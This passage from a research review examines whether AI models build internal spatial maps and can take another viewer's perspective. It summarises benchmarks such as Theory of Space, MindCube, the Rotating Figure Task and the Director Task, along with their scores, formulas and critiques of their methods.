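The tests for a map were decoding, geometry, use and inference, and the inference test needs some adjustment for images. A picture often shows directly that the bed is left of the desk, so the model can answer correctly without inference. A fair test would use questions about two objects that never appear in the same frame, or about the view from a place where the camera has never been.

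| Evidence | Decoding | Geometry | Use | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial IDs | Yes, for places in the picture | No, depth is mixed up with height | Yes, though perhaps with very large edits | Not shown |
| Order information from the vision encoder | Yes | Not shown beyond the picture | Yes | Not shown |
| Room layout after removing identity | Yes, for closeness | Weak | Not tested on answers; training on it helped | Modest, and only after training |
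| Text–image direction | Not a code for position | Does not apply | Yes, in text, and for more than space | Does not apply |

The representations that models have been shown to use mostly encode where objects are in the image. Tests have not shown that models use the representation that comes closest to the layout of a room. These results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, most with 14 billion or fewer, so larger models could differ.

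A researcher could connect the two halves by repeating the test of moving the desk to the opposite wall with a video of the small room that starts at the door and ends at the window. Editing a map of the room should shift the answers from the door and the window in opposite directions, while editing the desk's position in the picture would shift both in the same direction. The walk-through videos that Wang and Gao generated would suit a harder version of the test, because many frames show one object or none, so a model could relate the objects only by combining frames.

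## Asking a model to write down its map and use it

Decoding a map from a model's activations requires access to them, which companies such as OpenAI and Google do not give outsiders for their main models. Researchers can still test a closed model through its behaviour. They let it explore a place or read a description, ask it to write down where everything is, and compare this elicited map with the true layout. They then ask questions that a person with a map could answer.

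Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, tested an early form of this with their SPACE benchmark. A model watched a walk through one of ten environments, then had to pick the correct map from four sketches and find a shortcut that the walk had not used. With first-person images, GPT-4o picked the right sketch 33% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28%, where guessing would give 25%. People scored 97%. On the shortcut task, GPT-4o scored 6 and Claude 0, where 100 would mean always reaching the goal by the shortest path. Both models date from 2024, so these results are a historical baseline.

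### Exploring three rooms

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, had models explore on their own and write a map instead of choosing one. The main tests used 100 layouts, each with three connected rooms and 12 objects on a grid. A model starts at a random spot, knowing only the number of rooms and the names of the objects. At each step it can go to an object in view, turn, or look at the 90° in front of it. It decides when to stop, up to a limit of 20 steps.

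Every layout has a text version, in which a look returns phrases such as "chair is front-left and near", and an image version, in which a look returns a rendered picture. The phrases are coarse, so one look often doesn't determine an object's exact position. For instance, an object that is "front-left" at "mid" distance could be on any of three grid squares.

After exploring, the model answers 2,700 questions of nine kinds. Five kinds are about routes and the views along them, such as what the model would see after a series of moves. The other four are about the whole layout, such as the coordinates of every object.

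A model could fail these questions because it explored badly or because it reasoned badly about what it saw. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues added a passive condition, in which the model reads the record of an exploration by a simple program. They wrote two programs:

- The scout looks in all four directions, goes through a door, and repeats this until it has seen every room. It takes about nine steps.
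- The strategist keeps a list of the squares that each object could still occupy. It goes wherever a look would best narrow down the most uncertain object, and continues until each object has only one possible square.

The passive condition used the scout for images and the strategist for text. These are the average scores for the two best models, with people for comparison:

| Explorer | Text, passive | Text, active | Images, passive | Images, active |
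|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.4% | 72.0% | 57.1% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 81.5% | 60.5% | 57.3% |
| People | – | 86.7% | – | 96.4% |

OpenAI and Google released these models in late 2025, so the scores describe that generation, not the best models of late 2026. The human figures come from only three people, who explored five layouts in each version without measuring tools.

Gemini 3 Pro came close to the human score in text, but both it and GPT-5.2 were far behind with images. The fairest comparison of text and images uses the scout for both. Given the scout's record in text, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 86.7%, about 26 points above their passive scores with images. Most of the difficulty with images therefore seems to lie in extracting positions and directions, since the models reasoned well about the same layouts when text supplied them.

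Poor exploration also lowered scores. Compared with working from the scout's text record, GPT-5.2 scored 12 points lower after its own exploration, even though it took more steps than the scout (11.4 on average), and Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower. Zhang and colleagues read through the explorations and found that GPT-5.2 tended to head for each new door before it had finished looking around the room, while Gemini 3 Pro usually turned through a full circle first, much as the scout does.

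They also measured how quickly each explorer narrowed down the positions in the text version:

```
information gained = 1 − (Σ log₂ Cᵢ) / (N log₂ M)
```

N is the number of objects, M is the number of squares an object could occupy at the start, and Cᵢ is the number still possible for object i. If M is 400, narrowing every object to 20 squares gives a score of 0.5, and narrowing every object to one square gives 1. GPT-5.2 gained information quickly at first but levelled off, and it often stopped before it had determined every position. This hurt its performance more in larger layouts. With images, its active score was 8 points below its passive score in two rooms and 12 points below in four.

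### Scoring the map at every step

While a model explores, the researchers repeatedly ask it for a map of everything it has seen so far. The model writes this in JSON, a structured text format, with coordinates and a facing direction for each object. Its starting point is the origin and its starting direction counts as north. It also writes a small map of only what is in view, with its current position as the origin. Comparing the two maps can show whether an error came from misperceiving an object or adding it to the overall map incorrectly.

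The correctness of the final map is the average of three scores: the positions of objects, the directions between pairs of objects, and the directions that objects face. The position score is

```
position score = (K / N) · exp(−RMSE / L)
```

K is the number of objects on the map and N is the number in the scene. RMSE is the root mean squared error of the positions. L, the root mean squared distance of the true positions from the origin, adjusts for the size of the scene.

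In the small room, with the door as the origin, the bed is at (−2, 2), the desk at (2, 3) and the window at (0, 4). L is √(37/3), or 3.51. If a model places the bed and the desk correctly but puts the window at (0, 1), RMSE is √(9/3), or 1.73, and the position score is exp(−0.49), or 0.61. If it leaves the window out instead, the score is 2/3, or 0.67. A model can therefore score higher by leaving out an object than by misplacing it badly.

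Stability is the share of checks in which the map's entry for a previously seen object is at least as accurate as it was one step before.

| Score | Text: GPT-5.2 / Gemini 3 Pro | Images: GPT-5.2 / Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Final map, overall | 80.0% / 81.4% | 32.2% / 52.1% |
| Final map, positions | 75.1% / 75.5% | 42.0% / 62.5% |
| Final map, facing directions | 91.0% / 92.5% | 20.2% / 32.2% |
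| Newly seen objects, positions | 86.8% / 88.2% | 72.4% / 68.5% |
| Stability of positions | 67.6% / 67.7% | 56.4% / 62.0% |

With images, the models were near chance (25%, with four possible directions) at identifying which way objects face. This affected their answers too. In the passive image condition, both models scored about 84% on listing the objects they would face while turning on the spot, which requires knowing only where the objects are, but about 36% when they had to imagine standing at an object and facing the way it faces.

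Zhang and colleagues conclude from the stability scores that models overwrite correct entries with wrong ones. But the score counts a tiny worsening the same as a large one. A model that wrote each map from scratch, with random errors of the same typical size each time, would pass about half the checks on positions, or more if some errors were exactly equal. The scores with images are not far above half, so they may reflect random errors in writing the map more than the loss of earlier knowledge.

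Positions were also less accurate in the final map than in the small one. Forgetting could explain this, but so could errors in the model's estimate of its own position, which it needs to add an object to the overall map. With images, those estimates scored only 65% for GPT-5.2 and 74% for Gemini 3 Pro. The final score also counts objects the model never found.

### When objects move

The benchmark includes what its creators call a false-belief test. After the model first explores, the researchers secretly move or turn four objects. The model keeps its record of what it saw, explores again, and reports which objects changed. The researchers then check whether its new map is still biased towards the old layout, a bias they call belief inertia.

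For an object that moved, they compare three positions: the model's old entry, its new entry and the true new position.

```
inertia = cos(angle) · exp(−‖new entry − old entry‖² / 2σ²)
```

The angle is between two arrows from the true position, one to the new entry and one to the old entry. It is zero when the remaining error points directly toward the old entry. The second factor shrinks as the new entry gets further from the old one. The constant σ is the model's typical error for objects that did not move.

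Suppose the desk moves from (4, 3) to (0, 3), and σ is 1. If the model leaves the desk at (4, 3), the inertia is 1. If it writes (3, 3), the inertia is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. If it writes (0, 2), the map is still wrong, but the error is at a right angle to the line between the old and new positions, so the inertia is 0. For an object that turned, inertia is 1 if the model writes the same facing direction as before and 0 otherwise.

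| Measure | Text: GPT-5.2 / Gemini 3 Pro | Images: GPT-5.2 / Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying moved objects | 98.4% / 98.8% | 68.0% / 82.5% |
| Identifying turned objects | 97.9% / 98.7% | 14.3% / 23.9% |
| Inertia, position | 12.5% / 5.7% | 34.7% / 14.4% |
| Inertia, facing direction | 5.5% / 7.9% | 68.9% / 51.1% |

With text, both models updated their maps well. With images, GPT-5.2 kept exploring for about six steps after seeing the last changed object, so it often had the evidence in view but failed to act on it.

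The high inertia for facing directions could also come from misreading the images, because both models were poor at judging from a picture which way an object faces. If a model takes a chair to face north whenever it sees one, it will write "north" before and after the chair turns, whether or not it remembers its first map. A control could give the model the new images without the record of its first exploration. If it still wrote the old direction, memory could not be the cause. Inertia in position is better evidence that old maps persist, and it was much lower, especially for Gemini 3 Pro.

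This task differs from the Sally story, despite the shared term. Theory of Space tests whether a model can give up its own outdated belief, not whether it can track another person's. A model could update its map perfectly and still fail to work out what Sally believes, because that requires remembering the old location as her belief. Stanford AI Lab describes the benchmark's name as an analogy with theory of mind, and the scores are not evidence that the two abilities are linked.

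### The same layout written differently

In Martorell's grid game, a medium-sized Llama model did much worse in some formats than in others, and later studies found similar gaps in other models.

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* tested models from 2025 on mazes. Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 80–86% of mazes up to 7×7 squares when the prompt listed which squares connect, but only 16–34% when the prompt drew the maze as a text grid. The study concludes that the models' spatial reasoning depends on the format. But the list also makes the task easier, because it supplies the graph of neighbouring squares and the model can search for a route without working out the layout. With a drawn grid, the model first has to work out which characters are walls and which squares touch. The gap may therefore measure how well a model reads drawings made of text.

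*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on descriptions of 100 simulated houses, written in eight languages and in a structured format. In one task, the model had to write out a graph of which objects were in the house and what contained them. GPT-4o scored 93 out of 100 for descriptions in English, 55 in Arabic and 99 in the structured format. The graph doesn't need distances or directions to be correct, so it is a much weaker kind of map than the one in Theory of Space.

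Scores for written maps also depend on whether a model follows the output format. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored only 32 on the graphs in English, but it beat GPT-4o, 61 to 52, on questions about how actions had changed the house. It must have followed the descriptions fairly well to answer those questions, so its low graph score probably has more to do with how it wrote the graphs than with how well it followed the descriptions.

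The wording of a room's description can affect a model's accuracy even within a single language. For *SpatialText*, Jiang, Qin and Li (2026) had people describe photographed rooms either by compass directions or relative to an observer or an object, as in "to the left of the bed". DeepSeek-V3.2, a large model from 2025, answered 89% of questions correctly for the compass descriptions and 59% for the others. The two sets contained different mixes of questions, but the gap remains among questions about where objects are relative to one another, with 50 of 56 correct for compass descriptions and 12 of 28 for the others. On questions that only required recalling stated facts, the model scored 93–94% with both.

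Jiang and colleagues take results like these as evidence that models rely on word associations instead of a coherent map. Ambiguity could also contribute, since "left of the bed" can mean the bed's own left or the left as seen from the door. A compass description avoids this ambiguity and requires no conversion between frames.

People are sensitive to format too. In SPACE, their accuracy at picking the right sketch fell from 97% with first-person images to 67% with text grids, while GPT-4o's rose from 33% to 47%. People's lower accuracy with text grids doesn't mean they lack spatial maps. A gap between formats is evidence against a map only if the model can read both formats equally well, which a simple recall test in each format would help to check.

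### Training a model to draw before it reasons

*MindCube* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether writing down a map improves a model's answers. The model sees a few photographs of a place, taken from different positions, and answers questions about things outside the current view. For example, four photographs might show a jar from four sides, each with a different piece of furniture behind it. If the second photograph, taken from the jar's left, shows a bed behind the jar, then the bed is to the right of the jar from the first photograph's viewpoint.

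The benchmark was difficult for the models of 2025. Guessing would score about 32%, and the best of 17 models scored 48%. GPT-5 also scored 48% overall, but it answered 93% of questions correctly when the camera had turned on the spot and only 34% when the camera had moved around a central object.

The training experiments used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and a subset of 1,050 questions. Before training, the model scored 37.8%. Asking it to write a map and then reason raised this to 41.3%, though reasoning without a map gave 40.5%. Few of its maps were fully correct. Wang and colleagues then trained versions of the model on worked examples, varying what each version wrote before its answer. They trained some of these further with reinforcement learning, giving a small reward for correctly formatted output and a larger one for a correct answer.

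| Training | Written before the answer | Accuracy | Maps with all relations correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 37.8% | – |
| Examples | Nothing | 52.7% | – |
| Examples | Map | 54.3% | 45.5% |
| Examples | Reasoning | 55.4% | – |
| Examples | Map, then reasoning | 57.8% | 35.3% |
| Examples and reinforcement learning | Reasoning | 59.1% | – |
| Examples and reinforcement learning | Map, then reasoning | 61.3% | 35.3% |

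Accuracy rose from 37.8% to 57.8%, and then to 61.3% with reinforcement learning, but training on answers alone produced 15 of the first 20 points. Adding a map to the reasoning contributed about two points, both before and after reinforcement learning. With 1,050 questions, a difference of that size could be due to chance, although the version with a map scored higher both times. Reinforcement learning also left the share of fully correct maps unchanged, so the accuracy it added did not come from better maps.

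An earlier version of the study, *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reported higher figures, 60.8% and 70.7%. In the later version, Wang and colleagues attribute the higher figures to training maps that always listed the objects in a fixed spatial order, such as clockwise. A model can exploit this pattern without understanding the layout, so they now use a random order for their main results.

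### Whether the written map drives the answers

The map a model writes down might not be the representation it normally uses. The model could write the map only because someone asked, then answer the question another way. Qin and colleagues' experiments suggest how this could happen. A model that stores links between pairs of things could work out coordinates for the first time while writing the map.

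Some models can use a map when given one. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro the true map, both answered about 95% of questions correctly, with text and with images. The small model in MindCube could not do this before training. Its accuracy fell from 37.8% to 32.0% when it had a correct map in the prompt and did no reasoning.

The models' own maps were less useful to them. Asking GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write a map before answering slightly lowered their scores. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models' internal representation is richer than what they write down. That would explain the result, but it is also possible that the models have no overall map and answer from their record of observations. In that case, writing a map would add errors they could otherwise avoid.

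Across test cases, more accurate maps went with better answers. In text, the correlation was 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.47 for Gemini 3 Pro. With images, it was 0.57 and 0.65. Written maps are therefore useful for finding where a model fails, but the correlation doesn't show that the answers depend on them. A model that never looked into one of the rooms would write a worse map and give worse answers, even if it produced the two independently.

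MindCube provides more direct evidence that a model can write better maps without answering more accurately. The version that wrote a map and then answered without reasoning got 45.5% of its maps fully correct when the training maps listed objects in a random order, and 89% when the order was fixed. Its accuracy on the questions stayed at 54%. If the answers had depended mainly on the maps, nearly doubling the number of correct maps should have improved them. However, these maps contained only objects, so the model still had to work out where each photograph was taken from.

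Wang and colleagues give an example of the same separation within a single answer. After training on worked examples, the model drew a map that placed a clothes rack behind a jar in the first photograph, but its reasoning then placed a table there. Its final answer followed the reasoning, although the map implied a different answer. In their example from after reinforcement learning, the map, reasoning and answer agree.

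With an open-weight model, researchers could compare the written map with one decoded from the model's activations. They would train a probe to read object positions from the activations at the end of a room's description, before any request for a map, and then ask for the map and the answers in separate runs. The comparison is informative when the two maps disagree. If the probe puts the desk by the east wall, the written map puts it by the west wall, and the answers fit the east wall, the written map is a poor guide to what the model uses. Editing the activations to move the desk would be a stronger test. If the answers and the written map both changed to match, they would probably share a source. Theory of Space and MindCube do not make this comparison.

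A simpler test would also work on closed models. Researchers could let a model write its map, change the desk's position in that map, and then ask the question. If the answer matches the altered map, the model uses what it wrote. If the answer stays the same, the model is relying on the original observations or on some internal representation of them. The test can't show whether a model has a map when it isn't asked to write one.

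## Testing whether a model can take another's viewpoint

A model that can write down the layout of a room may still be wrong about what someone in the room sees. Perspective taking depends on both spatial skill and theory of mind, so a low score alone doesn't show which of them failed.

### What a test has to rule out

Suppose a card on the floor looks like a 6 from the camera and a 9 to a person standing opposite, and a model answers that the person sees a 6. The model may have misjudged which way the person faces, failed to work out how the card looks upside down, or taken the question to be about its own view. Control questions about what is on the card and which wall the person is facing can separate some of these causes.

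A test also needs many angles, because a shortcut can work at some and fail at others. Wrong answers are most useful when each points to a different cause. An answer of 6 repeats the camera's view, while an answer of 8 suggests that the model couldn't read the card. In FlipSet, a test that Wang and colleagues designed this way, about 76% of all answers from 103 models repeated the camera's view.

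### Accuracy by angle

Prunty and colleagues included both controls in their Rotating Figure Task. Each picture shows a person in a room from directly above, with a symbol on the floor, such as 6 or p, that becomes a different symbol when viewed upside down. At 0° the person shares the viewer's orientation, and at 180° they face the opposite way. Four OpenAI models answered 27,000 questions each: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, from 2024, and o4-mini and o3, which are from April 2025 and reason at length before answering.

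The models named the symbol correctly in 82–91% of the control pictures but were less accurate at telling which way the person faced. They did so poorly at this in pilot tests that the researchers drew an arrow along the person's line of sight. Even with the arrow, the models named the colour of the wall in front of the person correctly 40–72% of the time, or 44–80% when the researchers excluded headings close to a corner. GPT-4o-mini scored lowest both times, so many of its later errors may start with a misread heading.

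These are the scores on the Level 2 questions, by the angle between the person's view and the viewer's:

| Question | Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the symbol on the person's left or right? | GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 53% | 43% | 25% |
| | GPT-4o | 78% | 59% | 44% | 19% |
| | o4-mini | 86% | 66% | 63% | 80% |
| | o3 | 61% | 56% | 50% | 66% |
| What symbol does the person see? | GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
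| | GPT-4o | 31% | 28% | 34% | 54% |
| | o4-mini | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| | o3 | 60% | 37% | 33% | 72% |
| What symbol does the person see on their left (or right)? | GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 36% | 12% | 2% |
| | GPT-4o | 75% | 42% | 17% | 2% |
| | o4-mini | 80% | 47% | 25% | 28% |
| | o3 | 77% | 52% | 27% | 31% |

On the first two questions, o4-mini and o3 did worst at the middle angles and recovered when the person faced the opposite way. Prunty and colleagues attribute this to a mirroring shortcut, which swaps left and right, or turns the symbol upside down, if the person faces the viewer. The formula for converting positions in the small room shows why this works only at the extremes:

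```
right = (x − x₀) cos θ − (y − y₀) sin θ

θ = 0°:      right =  (x − x₀)
θ = 90°:     right = −(y − y₀)
θ = 180°:    right = −(x − x₀)
```

Swapping the left and right sides of the picture gives the right answer at 180°. At 90°, the answer depends on whether the symbol is higher or lower in the picture than the person, which this shortcut ignores.

The shortcut also predicts particular scores. Suppose the symbol always lies 20° to the left or right of the person's line of sight. If the person's heading is within 20° of 0° or 180°, the two possible positions fall in different halves of the picture, and the shortcut gets both right. At any other heading, both positions fall in the same half. The shortcut then gives the same answer for both and is right half the time. Averaged over each range of angles, the left–right scores would be:

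| Method | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the picture's left and right | 72% | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| Swap sides if the person faces the viewer | 72% | 50% | 50% | 72% |
| Rotate the scene without errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o-mini's left–right scores almost match the first row, and GPT-4o's are close to it. o3's scores look like a noisy version of the second row. o4-mini's scores have the same shape but are 13 to 16 points higher in the middle, so it probably had some way of handling intermediate angles. The 20° offset is only an example. The real offsets varied within 30°, but a different offset would change only the outer columns.

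A model that rotated the scene imperfectly might do worse as the angle grew, much as people take longer at larger angles, but it should not improve again at 180°. Ding and colleagues found a similar improvement in four-year-olds, who did better at 180° than at 90°.

Misread headings could also lower accuracy at the middle angles. When o4-mini only had to judge whether the person could see the symbol, it scored 99% at the smallest angles, 81–83% in the middle and 98% at the largest, so misread headings may explain part of its Level 2 dip. They explain o3's dip less well, because its visibility score stayed between 75% and 79% at every angle while its score for the symbol's appearance halved in the middle.

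Both models scored lower on questions that required both steps than expected from their scores on each step alone. At the largest angles, o4-mini got the side right 80% of the time and the appearance right 57% of the time. If the two steps succeeded independently, it would get both right about 46% of the time, but it scored 28%. The same calculation gives 47% for o3, which scored 31%.

*Why Multimodal Models Struggle with Spatial Reasoning* (Leonard, Woodard and Murray, 2025) tested the shortcut by writing it into the prompt. Without these instructions, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o answered all the Level 1 questions correctly but failed left–right questions at angles of about 90° or more. The prompt told the model to work out which way the person was looking, find which side the cube was on from the camera's view, and swap left and right if the person faced the camera. Accuracy rose at 180°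 but not between 90° and 180°. The instructions did not cover a person standing sideways, so this result shows the limits of the shortcut, not of prompting in general.

### When the heading is given

Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Recognition*, tested whether reading the person's heading is the main obstacle. Their Isle-Brick-V2 test consists of 144 pictures of a LEGO figure and one object, with the same seven questions about each. Because all the questions use the same pictures, they show at which step a model starts to fail. Here are five of the questions and four of the nine models, which date from 2024 and 2025:

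| Question | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many objects are there? | 100% | 95.8% | 100% | 97.2% |
| In which compass direction is the object from the figure? | 98.6% | 89.9% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Which way is the figure facing? | 72.9% | 55.6% | 64.6% | 47.2% |
| Does the figure see the object? | 87.5% | 56.2% | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| Where is the object from the figure's perspective? | 59.0% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 36.8% |

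Guessing would score 50% on whether the figure sees the object and about 32% on the last question, so three of these four models were barely above chance on both.

The figure sees the object if the object lies in the direction the figure is facing. The models could usually locate the object, so the researchers told them the figure's heading and asked again whether it could see the object. Accuracy improved only slightly, so the models had trouble combining the two directions even when given the one they found harder. However, the researchers capped replies at 128 tokens, which left little room to work through the steps. GPT-4o also did better at judging what the figure could see than at naming its heading. It may have recognised that a figure was turned towards an object without working out a compass direction.

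Some of the wrong answers reveal a default response. GPT-4-Turbo answered "east" for most figures, even in 27 of 36 pictures with compass letters printed on them and in all eight photographs of a real person. Other errors were unrelated to space, such as the 39 cases in which Claude 3 Sonnet rejected the question because a toy figure cannot see.

### Comparing a model with a brain

A model could fail these tests because it lacks the spatial information or because it does not use it. To investigate this, Leonard and colleagues used scans of one person's brain activity during videos of 180 kinds of human action. They gave frames from the same videos to LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model that had done about as well as GPT-4o on their perspective task.

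Leonard and colleagues measured how much the model's features differed between each pair of actions, and how much the brain responses did. The two sets of differences matched slightly less well in the dorsal stream, which handles location and guides movement, than in the ventral stream, which identifies things. In another analysis, they used regressions to predict the activity of each small volume of brain from the model's features, and these worked about as well for the dorsal stream as for the ventral. They suggest that the model's features contain spatial information that the model uses little.

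This comparison can show that the model's features contain information related to activity in a brain region, but not that the information is about viewpoints, because the recordings did not come from a perspective-taking task. Actions such as rowing and typing also differ in posture, movement and the objects involved, any of which might predict dorsal activity. The researchers tested the regressions on data that were not fully independent of the data used to fit them, which makes the predictions look better than they would on new videos. Only a causal intervention could show whether these features explain the model's failures.

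### Acting on what someone else sees

In the Director Task, a model has to use another person's viewpoint to follow an instruction. In Prunty and colleagues' version, the model sees a four-by-four grid of shelves from the front, and a director stands behind it. Some compartments have opaque backs, so the director can't see into them. If the director asks for the smallest star and the smallest one is in one of these compartments, the model should choose the smallest star that the director can see.

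The instructions can also require swapping left and right. "The leftmost star from your point of view" means the leftmost star in the picture, but "the leftmost star from my point of view" means the rightmost. A model that always or never swaps left and right will get one of these wrong.

| Model | No hidden competitor | Hidden competitor | Left–right, "your point of view" | Left–right, "my point of view" |
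|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.1% | 20.2% | 52.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 19.7% | 56.8% | 29.2% |
| o4-mini | 92.8% | 49.7% | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| o3 | 98.2% | 59.1% | 96.7% | 97.1% |

Every model did much worse when a hidden object also matched the description. To check whether the pictures were the problem, the researchers wrote out the same grids as text, naming each object and labelling the opaque compartments as blocked. With pictures, a matching hidden object lowered average accuracy from 74% to 29%. With text, accuracy was higher but still fell from 95% to 42%, so reading the pictures was only part of the difficulty.

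The director always stands exactly opposite, so a model can follow the left–right instructions just by mirroring, and o3's 97% doesn't show that it can rotate a scene. More surprisingly, o4-mini got only 19% correct here, although it usually got left and right correct for people facing the opposite way in the Rotating Figure Task. It could use the shortcut to answer a direct question about someone's left and right, but mostly failed to use it when an instruction required it.

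### How the question changes the answer

Two studies from 2026 gave newer models a simpler Director Task, with a few blocks on a table and a partition that hides one of them from the director. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in August without letting them reason in writing. The models correctly listed the blocks the director could see 71.3% of the time, but moved the right block only 12.0% of the time. Seven of the nine, including GPT-5.5, didn't move the right block in any of the 12 scenes, while Gemini 3 Pro did in all 12. When the prompt first asked which blocks the director could see, the average for moving the right block rose to 59.3%.

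People also make this kind of mistake. Zhang, Sun and colleagues cite a version of the test in which adults reached for the hidden object 24% of the time and children aged about six 52%.

*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, October 2026) reports the opposite effect. In each of its 160 scenes, a director asked for "the largest block", but the largest block was hidden from the director. When the prompt contained no other question, five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. Asking first which blocks the director could see raised that rate by 12 to 88 percentage points across the six models, even though they mostly listed the visible blocks correctly.

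Guo and colleagues think the first question changes how a model interprets the second. After a question about the director's view, the model may take "Which number will you move?" as a question about its own view. Two results support this. Changing the wording to "Which number does the director want you to move?" lowered the error rate by 12 to 76 points. And when the prompt stated that the director did not know about the hidden blocks and was referring only to visible ones, fewer than 1% of replies gave a correct list but still chose the hidden block.

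Both studies tested GPT-5.5. Without the extra question, it got no scenes right in August but very rarely chose a hidden block in October. The studies used different scenes, labels and wording, and the October models could reason before answering, so it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. A correct report followed by a wrong action is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use another's viewpoint, unless the researchers also test the action without asking for the report.

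GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies, even with the extra question. But working out what a partition hides is a Level 1 judgement, so this result is weak evidence of whether Astra can work out someone else's left and right.

Level 2 scores for other 2026 models are much lower. *LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the perspective-taking part of the OmniSpatial benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra, a lower-cost model from July 2026, scored 81% on questions from the camera's viewpoint, 56% on those from the viewpoint of a person or object in the scene, and 53% on those from an imagined observer's viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, scored 84%, 48% and 46% at its higher reasoning setting. These scores are not broken down by angle, so we can't tell from them whether the models still rely on mirroring.

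### Giving the model help

Most remedies make the other viewpoint explicit, so the model has less to transform. *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* describes a January 2026 method that adds special tokens to the input. One set uses body cues to mark whether a person shares the viewer's perspective or has the opposite one. With these tokens, a model could mirror the view but could not handle a person standing sideways. A second set gives the positions and orientations needed for a rotation. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) supplies structured 3D information in the other viewer's frame of reference. It required no training and raised scores on questions requiring a change of viewpoint by 8 to 11 points in four models, including GPT-4o.

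LeRF trains a model to predict where another viewer is and where their front, left and up directions point. A simple program draws these directions as arrows on the picture, and the model then answers from the marked picture. LeRF raised the accuracy of its starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 47% to 54% for viewpoints in the scene and from 45% to 56% for imagined ones, but lowered it from 80% to 74% on questions from the camera's own viewpoint.

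Some agents also use outside tools. *Space-X* (November 2026) records the target, the observer's position and the facing direction separately, then checks them against the original images. It scored 78.5% on MMSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about several images, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 74.2% on its own. Only some of these questions involve perspective taking. Agents with tools can still imagine a viewpoint wrongly, which *S-Agent 2.0* (October 2026) lists as one of its two remaining kinds of grounding failure.

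WorldMind goes further by giving the model a separate simulator of new viewpoints. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldMind*, connected Qwen3-VL-8B to a model that predicts how a scene would look after a camera movement. The VLM chooses a movement, the simulator carries it out, and a small adapter passes the simulator's internal features back to the VLM. The VLM can then answer or ask for another movement. The researchers trained the VLM and the adapter but left the simulator unchanged. These are the results from November 2026:

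| Set-up | VSI-Bench | MMSI-Bench | MindCube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 57.4% | 29.4% | 40.9% |
| More reasoning in text | 55.9% | 29.7% | 40.7% |
| Simulator returns pictures (small-scale test) | 63.4% | 33.6% | 48.4% |
| Simulator returns features (small-scale test) | 65.2% | 36.2% | 48.5% |
| Full WorldMind | 71.1% | 43.4% | 59.2% |

More reasoning in text made almost no difference, while new views helped on all three benchmarks. Returning features instead of pictures added at most 2.6 points, so most of the benefit in the small-scale test came from having a new view in either form. The full system improved most on questions that depend on viewpoint. On VSI-Bench, accuracy rose from 65% to 87% on relative direction, but only from 67% to 71% on counting objects.

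Models can also reach such scores without a simulator. The MindCube researchers trained a smaller model to draw maps and reason, and its best version scored 61% on their benchmark. WorldMind's 43% on MMSI-Bench shows what a simulator adds to a small model, but Gemini 4 Argon scored far higher alone, so the result doesn't tell us what the best models need.

### Whether assisted success counts as the model's own map

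If a spatial map has to be internal to the model, WorldMind's success doesn't show that Qwen3-VL-8B has one, because the simulator transforms the scene and the VLM reads the result. The VLM still needs some spatial knowledge to request a useful view. To find out what someone at the window of the small room sees, it has to locate the window and determine which way the person faces. But it can do both without being able to work out the view itself. The VLM and simulator together might still qualify as having a map, just as a person can find their way through an unfamiliar city with a paper map.

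Xiao and colleagues trained and tested one version of LeRF using the same steps but without drawing the predicted axes on the picture. It scored 57.2% overall, compared with 58.0% for the version with drawn axes and 54.3% for a version that skipped the training on predicting axes. The model therefore kept some of the benefit without the drawing. For imagined viewpoints, however, accuracy was 49% without the drawing and 56% with it.

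Drawing the axes incorrectly tests how much the model relies on them. When the researchers turned the axes by 90°, overall accuracy fell only from 58.0% to 54.1%. A model that read its answers off the axes would have got most questions about other viewpoints wrong, so LeRF must have relied largely on something else, such as its own estimate of the viewer's orientation. Qwen3-VL's perspective-taking scores fell after researchers deleted its text–image direction, which also suggests that models have some internal means of taking viewpoints.

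The same two tests would work on WorldMind. Researchers could switch off the simulator after training and compare the VLM with one trained on the same questions without a simulator. If the VLM trained with the simulator did better, it would have learned something about viewpoints that it could use without the simulator. Researchers could also make the simulator return the view from the door when the VLM requested the view from the window. If the VLM's answers then matched the view from the door, it would be relying on the simulator for the viewpoint.

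## Comparing spatial and theory-of-mind scores across models

To find out whether models that are better at space are also better at theory of mind, researchers can give both kinds of test to many models and correlate the scores. The correlation coefficient r measures how far models that score above average on one test also do so on the other:

```
r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )
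```

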